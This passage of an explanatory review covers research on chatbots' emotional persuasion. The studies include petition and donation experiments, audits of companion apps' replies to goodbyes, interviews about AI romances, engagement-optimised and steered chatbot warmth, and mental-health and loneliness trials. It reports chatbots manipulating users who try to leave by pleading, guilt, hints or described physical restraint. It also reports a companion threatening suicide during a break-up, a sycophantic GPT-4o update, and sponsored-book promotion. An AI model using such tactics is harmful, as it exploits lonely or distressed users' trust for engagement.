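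The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly ever for the others. Almost no sponsored books were described without this language, so it is impossible to tell how much it helped. The best predictors of a sale were warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. As in the DeepMind experiments, the models chose these tactics themselves, so the links may not be causal.

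Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot created real conviction, since people valued the books it had pushed as much as others valued books they had chosen more freely. A more modest explanation is that all the books matched what the person had asked for, so they lost little by switching. Either way, the chatbot changed which book people chose but had no detectable effect on how much they valued it.

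### Signing and giving

The best test of whether emotional appeals lead people to act is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page.

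In the second experiment, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies, including one that used vivid images, empathy and moral outrage.

| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies available to the model | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
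| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Emotional appeal, anticipated regret, and two others | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Appealing to emotion therefore worked, but so did every other approach, and getting people to make a plan worked at least as well. Facts about the issue worked least well, although they had been among the best ways to change opinions.

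Across versions of the chatbot, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. This evidence is limited because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, and their effects on signing were fairly similar, which would make a real correlation hard to see.

The chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Similarly, a companion app that asks a fond user to renew her subscription only has to get her to act on a feeling she already has.

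*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's personality affects donations. For three minutes, 360 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, for eight personalities in all. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

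Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbot personalities, or between emotional and rational chatbots. People gave slightly more to pessimistic chatbots, but the difference was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The pessimistic chatbots also put people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and less competent.

One result from the same experiment appears to favour emotion. Each extra point of empathy for the cause went with €1.89 more in donations, and each extra point of closeness to the chatbot with €1.00 more. However, people rated their empathy and closeness after donating, and someone who has just given money to a charity may well decide that she cares about it. People in a better mood also gave more, even though the chatbots that worsened people's mood raised at least as much. A company that relied on these correlations could easily misjudge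 which feelings to encourage.

In the last of the experiments against human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Participants could give the charity real money, up to the full amount of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

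The researchers had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but people still rated it higher than the canvassers for empathy and for stirring their emotions. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. But they also suggest that an appeal can be factual and emotional at once, as when it describes what a pound buys for a hungry child.

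### From one conversation to weeks of attachment

None of these experiments shows how people respond to requests from a chatbot they have grown attached to. Most participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for three to fifteen minutes. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

Persuasion fades with time. In the 77,000-person study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

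A companion app can repeat the conversation. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of any change survives a month. If the effects added up, one conversation a month would eventually hold the opinion about 17 points from where it started, measured just after each conversation, because about 7 of those points would survive until the next conversation added 10 more. Daily conversations could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if people got bored of hearing the same case and started to notice the pattern, but these experiments don't show which would happen.

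Warmth could therefore matter even if it doesn't make any single argument more persuasive. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to persuading people to act is getting them to engage with the chatbot at all. Payment gave participants in these experiments a reason to stay. Users of a commercial chatbot need another reason, and a pleasant manner is an obvious candidate.

Attachment might also make each request from a chatbot more effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note, as a limit of their experiments with strangers, that people are unusually responsive to messages from friends. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend might respond to it in the same way. After weeks of conversation, the chatbot would also know what she worries about and when she is most likely to say yes. Personalisation makes political arguments only very slightly more persuasive, but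 this is poor evidence about the effect of such intimate knowledge, because knowing someone's opinion on a policy is very different from knowing about her divorce.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues had nearly the right design to test whether warmth makes people easier to persuade over time. Half the participants spent a month debating policy with a steered chatbot, and if warmth has this effect, their opinions should have moved further at the warmer settings. But the trial's main results do not include changes in political opinion.

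The closest measure among those results is reliance, which covers acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Warmth raised reliance only slightly, but talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points out of 100. That gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People who discussed their own lives also became more comfortable disclosing personal information than those who debated policy. Some of the difference in reliance is unsurprising, since a conversation about a difficult manager is more likely to produce advice to act on than a debate about housing policy. Even so, a company that wanted users to follow its chatbot's advice might gain more by getting them to talk about their lives than by making the chatbot warmer.

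## How do companion apps use emotion to keep people, and what would steering add?

Companion apps exist to get people talking about themselves, and most earn more when people talk longer. Their methods of keeping people are easiest to see when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded how six popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes, then ran experiments on how such responses affect people.

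### Saying goodbye to a companion

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 farewell phrases and found at least one of them in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. More than half of the longest conversations contained one. A company can therefore detect many departures with a list of phrases and respond before the user leaves.

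In the audit, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of them judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They classed 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%.

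Only the apps' side of these farewells was real, though the paper calls them "real farewells". Four exchanges are also too few for a relationship to form, so the replies show how the apps respond to someone who has barely used them.

In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. The software then had them send a goodbye, and the chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative line taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows results from the audit and both experiments. The percentages total more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

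| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages people then sent | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
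| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people chatting for longer. The most effective was the hint, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell the user one more thing before they left. People who read it sent another 3.60 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The paper reports this as an increase of up to 14 times.

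The increase is large partly because the starting point was low. With the hint, people stayed for 98 seconds after saying goodbye instead of 16. If 11.5% of conversations include a goodbye, as on Flourish, those extra 82 seconds would lengthen the average conversation by about nine seconds. The gain would be greater among heavy users, who say goodbye more often.

Some of the effect may also have little to do with emotion, since "one more thing" invites an obvious reply and a neutral farewell ends the conversation. The researchers could have tested this by having the chatbot ask a dull question, such as whether the user wanted a summary of the chat.

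De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt on reading the chatbot's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after each tactic but none of the extra time, probably because people wrote back briefly to complain. Enjoyment did not explain why people continued. Neither did guilt, which is unsurprising because they had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

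The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant reassured a pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Another, whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back after eight in the evening.

A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. A company therefore doesn't need to build up attachment before using this tactic. But comparing 5 minutes with 15 gives weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year, and guilt could affect that person much more.

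### The tactics that cost the company most

The last column of the table shows why a company might avoid the more dramatic tactics. Pleading raised people's intention to quit from 46 to 70, and physical restraint raised it to 74. Both also made people more willing to criticise the app to others and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had no significant effect on any of these.

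These people were imagining an app they had never used, and people who intend to quit may not do so. But there is some evidence of a real reaction. After the first of these experiments, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, where others described theirs as clingy, whiny or possessive.

De Freitas said in an interview with Karpas (*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026) that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses the hint. In the experiment, though, participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. This didn't make them want to leave the app. De Freitas also suggested that tactics people fail to notice may be especially harmful, because people are then unaware of the tactics that work best on them.

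Pleading is about the worst of the five tactics for a company, since it produced the fewest extra messages and one of the strongest urges to quit. Yet a chatbot steered to be needier would presumably plead. The more profitable tactic relies on withholding information, and it isn't clear that a warmth vector would make a model do that.

### Break-ups and quarrels

The longer a relationship lasts, the more material a chatbot has for emotional appeals. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The chatbots included Replika and Character.AI, but also ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

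One woman decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another said that when she tried to break up with a possessive character, it threatened to kill itself. A third described quarrels in which her companion blocked her and she had to win it back. Her app limited free messages each day, and arguments used them up quickly, so she had to pay to make peace.

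Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these systems to keep users. Their interviews are good evidence that such exchanges happen, but not of who designed them. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues, who talked to popular characters on Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, has the same problem. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a jealous boyfriend character who blocks the door may be following a description that a user wrote. The company is still responsible for offering the character to everyone else, but it may not have planned what he says.

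The study also can't show how common these experiences are. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by contacting some who had posted publicly about their relationships. Participants also chose which messages to share.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that were only role-play. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the histories. They found harm connected to the relationship with the AI, such as distress or dependency, in 10.5%.

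The 63.2% figure sounds worse than it is. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, followed by sharing details of one's private life, which is what people use these apps for. The annotators found emotional dependence on the AI in 16 histories, or 14%. Only five contained any suggestion from the user that they no longer needed to talk to other people.

The behaviours were also concentrated in a few histories, with five of the 114 containing 61% of all the messages that annotators marked. Looking at an app's average user may therefore not show who is at risk, and a small number of people may account for much of the attachment a company benefits from. The study examined what users wrote and did not test whether chatbots' tactics caused it.

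### Does any company steer its chatbot's tone?

There is no public evidence that any company uses activation steering to set the emotional tone of a commercial chatbot. A company could be doing so unnoticed, because it would have little reason to announce it and users could not see it. But everything found in the audit and the interviews can be explained without steering.

A few lines in a system prompt could produce every tactic in the table. Training could also produce them, even if nobody designed it with farewells in mind. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many scenes of lovers begging each other to stay, and further training on what keeps users chatting would favour such pleas. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the tactics come from instructions, training or optimising the model for engagement.

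Companies can also buy fine control over a chatbot's personality without directly editing its activations. Emotion Machine sells a dashboard on which product managers and designers can change a character's personality and hear the difference in its next message. The system works through "context engineering", which means controlling the text the model reads.

The closest thing to a commercial market for steering was a service from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* promotes adjusting a model's internal features as an alternative to prompts and fine-tuning, and describes work with customers. In February 2026 the company added a notice that it had retired its demonstration and developer interface. It didn't say there whether anyone had used them to adjust warmth.

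Anthropic has shown that steering can work in a public product. For a day in May 2024, it let people talk to a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge at every opportunity, because the company had strengthened one of the model's internal features. Nobody could have mistaken this demonstration for the ordinary Claude.

Several technology companies have also taken part in research on steering for individual users. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, presents three interfaces that let people steer a chatbot towards their own preferences, such as cheap or luxurious restaurants. The researchers tested the interfaces with 14 people. *FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind RedNote, presents a method that calculates new steering vectors for each request from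 the user's history. The paper describes the method as ready for real-world use, but the researchers tested it on writing and web tasks, not on emotional tone.

Companies also have a practical reason to choose another method. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fine-tuning a model on examples of a personality gives more robust results than either prompting or steering. A company that wants one stable character for all its users can train it once. Steering becomes more attractive when the company wants to keep changing the setting, which it might do in three main ways.

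### One warmth setting, chosen by product tests

A company could test several levels of warmth on its users and keep the one that performs best. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how the result could depend on the length of the test.

Suppose a company is choosing between a cold chatbot and a warm one, and its users respond as the trial's participants did. The product team gives each version to a few thousand people for a day and asks how engaging they found it. The warm version scores 11 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the team releases it.

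If the team had waited four weeks, the lead would have been only 4 points. It could also have asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Over the month, this separation distress averaged 6.0 points higher with the warm versions, and the gap was growing. Each extra unit of steering strength added 0.61 points a week to the rise in distress. The warm settings averaged 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, a difference of 1.5 units, so the gap widened by about

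0.61 × 1.5 ≈ 0.9 points a week

This implies a gap of roughly 5 points in the first week and 7 in the fourth, if it grew steadily.

| Warm version compared with cold, in points out of 100 | First-day test | Four-week test |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people find it | 11 higher | 4 higher |
| How sad they feel when conversations end | Not measured | About 7 higher |
| Team's likely decision | Release the warm version | Depends on how the team views sadness |

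The longer test might not change the decision. The warm version is still ahead on engagement, and a team responsible for renewals might welcome the sadness, because people in the trial who felt sadder when conversations ended were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. A longer test protects users only if someone at the company counts their distress as a harm.

People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and fell faster at warmer settings, so the sadness was not a sign that the relationship was improving.

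Nobody on the team has to intend any manipulation. Everyone involved could honestly say that they gave users what they liked.

A real company would probably measure how long people used the chatbot instead of asking them how engaging it was, and would compare versions that differed less than the trial's warm and cold ones.

Chai has used a similar process on real customers, although without steering. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at Chai Research described training a second model to predict from users' past behaviour which replies would keep people chatting. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

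The scoring model would have favoured anything that kept people talking, whether a plea, a cliffhanger or a good joke. It had no instruction to be emotional or manipulative. In the audit about two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial companion apps, so optimising for retention does not automatically produce the most manipulative goodbyes. However, Chai may have changed its methods by then.

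The chatbot in that research was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model, so the company had the access needed for steering, but it got its results by choosing between finished replies.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how a short test can mislead a company that is not trying to exploit anyone. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model in ChatGPT very sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, the company said it had trained the update with a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check.

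Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. It concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In this case, public ridicule limited how far the company could go. People noticed the flattery because it was so extreme, and a milder version might have lasted much longer. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people also liked the warmest setting less than a moderate one. Both cases suggest that users dislike excess, which would push a company towards moderate warmth but not neutrality.

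Habituation is a weaker limit than it appears, because a company can't necessarily turn a chatbot's warmth back down when its appeal fades. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions similar to grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. A company that raises the warmth for a small early gain could be unable to lower it again because its most attached customers object. The trial gives no direct evidence on this, because nobody's setting changed during the month.

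### A change when someone leaves, cancels or buys

A company could also change the chatbot's tone only at certain moments. Software could raise the steering strength when a user says goodbye, opens the cancellation page or reaches the limit on free messages, then lower it afterwards.

Chawla and Dhiman have shown that this kind of steering is technically feasible. Their texting partner was scheduled to switch between warm and distant 24 times. Its tone moved in the intended direction at 18 to 21 of those switches and in the wrong direction at only one or two, depending on which AI rater judged the replies. Changing a randomly chosen activation on the same schedule moved the tone as intended at only 7 to 9. A company would only need to replace the schedule with a trigger, such as one of the farewell phrases that De Freitas and colleagues searched for.

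The switching had side effects. When the character was in a distant mood, it sometimes refused to do a simple multiplication and said it did not care about maths. This might frustrate a subscriber who wanted help with homework, although the programmer found it charming.

The farewell experiments are the best evidence that a message at the right moment changes behaviour, but they don't show that steering would work better than fixed text. Every participant got a fixed line, and the most effective one was the hint. A company could insert that line with a prompt or ordinary software. Steering would mainly let it vary the intensity of the emotion from one goodbye to the next, and in these experiments the more intense emotional lines were the ones that made people want to quit.

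A company has much less to lose by pleading with a user who is cancelling than with one who is saying good night. The first has already decided to stop paying, while the second will probably be back the next day, so a message that annoys her risks months of subscription fees for about a minute of extra use. An attached user might also respond to pleading more strongly than the strangers in the experiments did. For both reasons, a company would probably be most tempted to use emotion when a user cancels. No experiment has tested this with real subscribers to a companion app, and the law limits how companies may obstruct cancellation.

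There is even less evidence on purchases. The woman who paid to end her quarrels shows how a change of mood could lead to a sale, but this is one account, and the quarrels may not have been deliberate. In the experiment with sponsored books, instructing a chatbot to promote certain titles was enough to change what people chose, so a company that wanted sales would have a simpler method than emotional steering.

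A sudden change in tone also puts the company's reputation at risk, because users can notice it. If a companion is relaxed all month but sounds desperate on the day a user cancels, the user may suspect that the emotion is meant to keep them subscribed. Users can also share screenshots that show the change, which they couldn't do if the emotional setting were constant.

### Adjusting to each user's mood

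The most ambitious use of steering would be to adjust its strength to how each user seems to feel. This could be entirely kind, since someone who has just lost a parent probably wants a gentler reply than someone asking for a recipe. But the same system could also detect that a particular user stays longest when he is lonely and the chatbot acts needy.

Researchers have built most of the parts of a system that could steer a chatbot differently for each user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that stores a steering direction and strength for each user and each category of preference, and updates them from the user's ordinary feedback. The adjustment runs entirely on the user's device. If the feedback were instead how long the user stayed, a system like this could learn to make one person's chatbot needy and another's reserved, without any employee choosing either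 setting.

The company would also need to recognise vulnerable or attached users, and work by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that it could. They tested whether open-weight language models could detect the 14 behaviours in their study and got satisfactory results for 12. They want to use such detectors to protect people, by intervening more strongly as signs of overreliance accumulate. A company could use the same detectors to find the customers who are least likely to leave.

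The detectors would make many mistakes at first. In the tests, one message in five showed the behaviour being detected, but annotators had marked only 178 of 12,726 user messages (1.4%) as emotional dependence. The best detector for it scored 0.78 on a measure that combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If it did equally well on both, a rough calculation suggests that only about one alarm in six would be correct when 1.4% of messages show dependence. The true share may be higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the tests. A company could also wait for repeated alarms about the same person, which would be much more reliable than a single one.

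No published experiment shows that adjusting warmth to each user's mood keeps people longer than giving everyone the same moderately warm chatbot. The closest evidence, from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, is discouraging for companies. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, even though people clearly noticed it. But the trial did not test whether matching warmth to the user has an effect.

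A system like this could also hurt both the company and the user. If it raised the chatbot's warmth whenever someone sounded unhappy, it would probably raise sycophancy too, making the chatbot most agreeable when the person most needed an honest answer. Agreeing with a desperate user's worst idea could damage the company's reputation far more than clinging to a user who is trying to say goodbye.

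Adjusting the warmth for each user would also weaken the limits on the other two uses. The system would learn when each person starts to find the warmth excessive, so it would be less likely to reach that point. It could vary the tone to delay boredom. Users who compared screenshots would expect their companions to differ, so they would have little reason to suspect that the company was changing the settings to keep them.

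## When does warmth help people in companion and mental-health apps?

A company can want people to come back without exploiting them. A therapist also hopes that her clients will return next week, and her warmth is one reason they do. But she is working towards the day when they no longer need her, and a company that depends on subscriptions may not share that goal.

### The bond between therapist and client

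Psychologists call this working relationship the therapeutic alliance. It consists of a personal bond and agreement on the goals of treatment and how to reach them. Clients with a stronger alliance tend to improve more, probably because people who trust their therapist share more, try exercises they would rather avoid and keep coming to sessions. Improvement could also strengthen the alliance, since people who are getting better have good reason to like their therapist.

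*Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that people rated their alliance with chatbots at 3.36 out of 5 on average. This is close to the scores of human therapists who provide cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. On the questions about the bond, chatbots averaged 3.80. If both averages come from the same studies and the three parts of alliance (bond, goals and methods) count equally, chatbots scored only about 3.1 for agreeing on goals and methods. A companion app could score very well on the bond without helping anyone towards a goal.

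### Chatbots as treatment

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on therapy dialogues prepared by experts. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, NEJM AI, 2025). They randomly gave 106 of them Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

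Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among people who used Therabot, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. But people on the waiting list improved too. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores fell by 7.93 points over eight weeks with Therabot and by 4.22 without it, so the chatbot accounts for about 3.7 points, slightly less than half of the improvement.

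Users rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot at 3.59, similar to ratings in ordinary outpatient therapy. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, said the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

However, staff checked Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. That is about one intervention for every four people. At that rate, an app with a million similar users would need more than 250,000 interventions in eight weeks. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

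*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, a larger trial by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety fell 2.17 points more with the chatbot than with group therapy, and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, so the chatbot's advantage over it shows little beyond its advantage over waiting. The chatbot also reduced depression by 1.99 points more than waiting did, but made no difference to post-traumatic stress. Reichman University ran the trial in collaboration with Kai.ai, the platform being tested.

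Students who felt a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more and improved more. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned students to the chatbot at random but could not control how strong an alliance they felt.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a less encouraging result from a trial of the chatbot Wysa among London patients waiting for talking therapy. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount with Wysa (2.62 points) as without it (2.59 points). With 76 patients, 30 of whom dropped out, the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

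Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list cannot show which part of the chatbot helps. People with Therabot got exercises, daily reminders, attention at any hour and a kind tone, while people on the waiting list got none of these. An older trial used a better comparison, testing the chatbot Woebot against a self-help e-book. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that Woebot reduced depressive symptoms more than the e-book did over two weeks. This suggests that conversation adds something to written advice, but the benefit may not come from warmth.

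Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health in the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, but most participants were not patients and the chatbot offered no treatment. Researchers could test whether warmth helps during treatment by giving patients the same exercises from a warm chatbot and a neutral one. Warmth might help people finish a treatment that works, even if it does little by itself.

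### Relief from loneliness

Companion apps are usually marketed as company rather than treatment. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the other person did, and more than YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 participants, mostly because of a confusing question, but the findings held when they put these people back in.

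De Freitas (2026) reviews this work, which he co-wrote, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. He attributes the relief from loneliness mainly to people feeling heard, which is a good argument for at least some warmth. Another study found the same relief after each conversation during a week of daily use, but the effect did not build up from one day to the next.

Other people seem to reduce loneliness more than supportive chatbots do. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for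 Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but was no better at reducing loneliness.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth can't explain this. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were more likely to respond with empathy when texting a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas offers more mundane explanations: the human pairs had met briefly in person, and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations.

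If Li is right, one worry is that companies could make chatbots seem to need support. De Freitas argues that some apps already do this by having their chatbots plead with users who try to leave. He calls this capturing the caregiving system, the instinct to look after someone in distress. The user then feels that leaving would mean both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who needs them. Caring for a chatbot mostly leads to more time with it, rather than to the friendship that can come from caring for a fellow student.

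In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting.

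This is useful evidence that not everyone who tries a companion becomes dependent on it. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, since the researchers chose the app for their participants. Six of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered the follow-up were still using the app, and a company can earn good money from a devoted minority.

The most troubling randomised result comes from the French experiment in which four weeks of personal conversations with chatbots left people lonelier, even though they enjoyed the conversations. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they also became less satisfied with their lives, ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family than people who carried on as normal.

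In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to an app called Flourish or a waiting list. Over six weeks, loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster with the app. Students with the app also felt calmer and ended with a higher positive mood score. The difference in mood was enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

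Flourish's chatbot suggests things to do with other people, such as paying someone a compliment, while participants in the French experiment just talked about themselves. That could explain why the results differ, though nobody has tested Flourish with and without those suggestions. Some caution is also needed because two of the researchers work for Flourish and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also led the audit in which Flourish was the only app with no manipulative farewells.

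### Heavy users and long-term users

Trials that last a few weeks can't show how using a companion app for a year affects people, so researchers also follow people who already use one. But unhappy people may use these apps more, which would make the apps look harmful even if they were not.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked longest ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

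The researchers did randomly assign people to a text chatbot, one with a professional-sounding voice or one with an emotionally expressive voice. For a given amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed. But adjusting for use may hide a harm. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the professional one and 4.4 typing. If an expressive voice makes people dependent by getting them to talk for longer, the adjustment removes that effect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

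*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing. The researchers conclude that AI companions may displace human contact.

Their evidence fits that account but only weakly supports it. They measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with wellbeing, so they can't tell which changed first. The estimated effect through lost human contact was also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing per standard deviation of chatbot engagement. Engagement in the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The French experiment is better evidence of displacement because it randomly assigned people to use chatbots.

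### Why the same warmth is riskier in a mental-health app

Much of the value of warmth in a mental-health app is that it gets people to talk. It also leads people to use the app at their worst moments. Use of Therabot rose in the middle of the night, when people are tired and have nobody else to ask for a second opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models' extra errors were most common when users said they were sad.

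People in distress also reveal what frightens them and whom they have lost, and a company can use this information to help them or to keep them using the app. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that Cleverbot conversations in which users mentioned being lonely lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the rest. Software trained to maximise time in the app could therefore learn to keep such users lonely.

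People give more weight to advice from a chatbot that acts like a therapist. In the steering trial, talking about personal matters also made people rely more on the chatbot. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and found that signs of disruption to users' lives were especially common when the companion acted as a coach or guardian. The posts are self-reports from people who chose to write about their companions, but they suggest that even a non-romantic chatbot can take over too much of someone's life.

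Selling is also different in companion and mental-health apps. People can ignore an offer for a better photo app or compare prices, but a user who has spent a month telling a chatbot about her divorce would have to start again elsewhere. If the company shows her an offer while she is crying, it is using the trust she needed to get help.

### Telling care from exploitation

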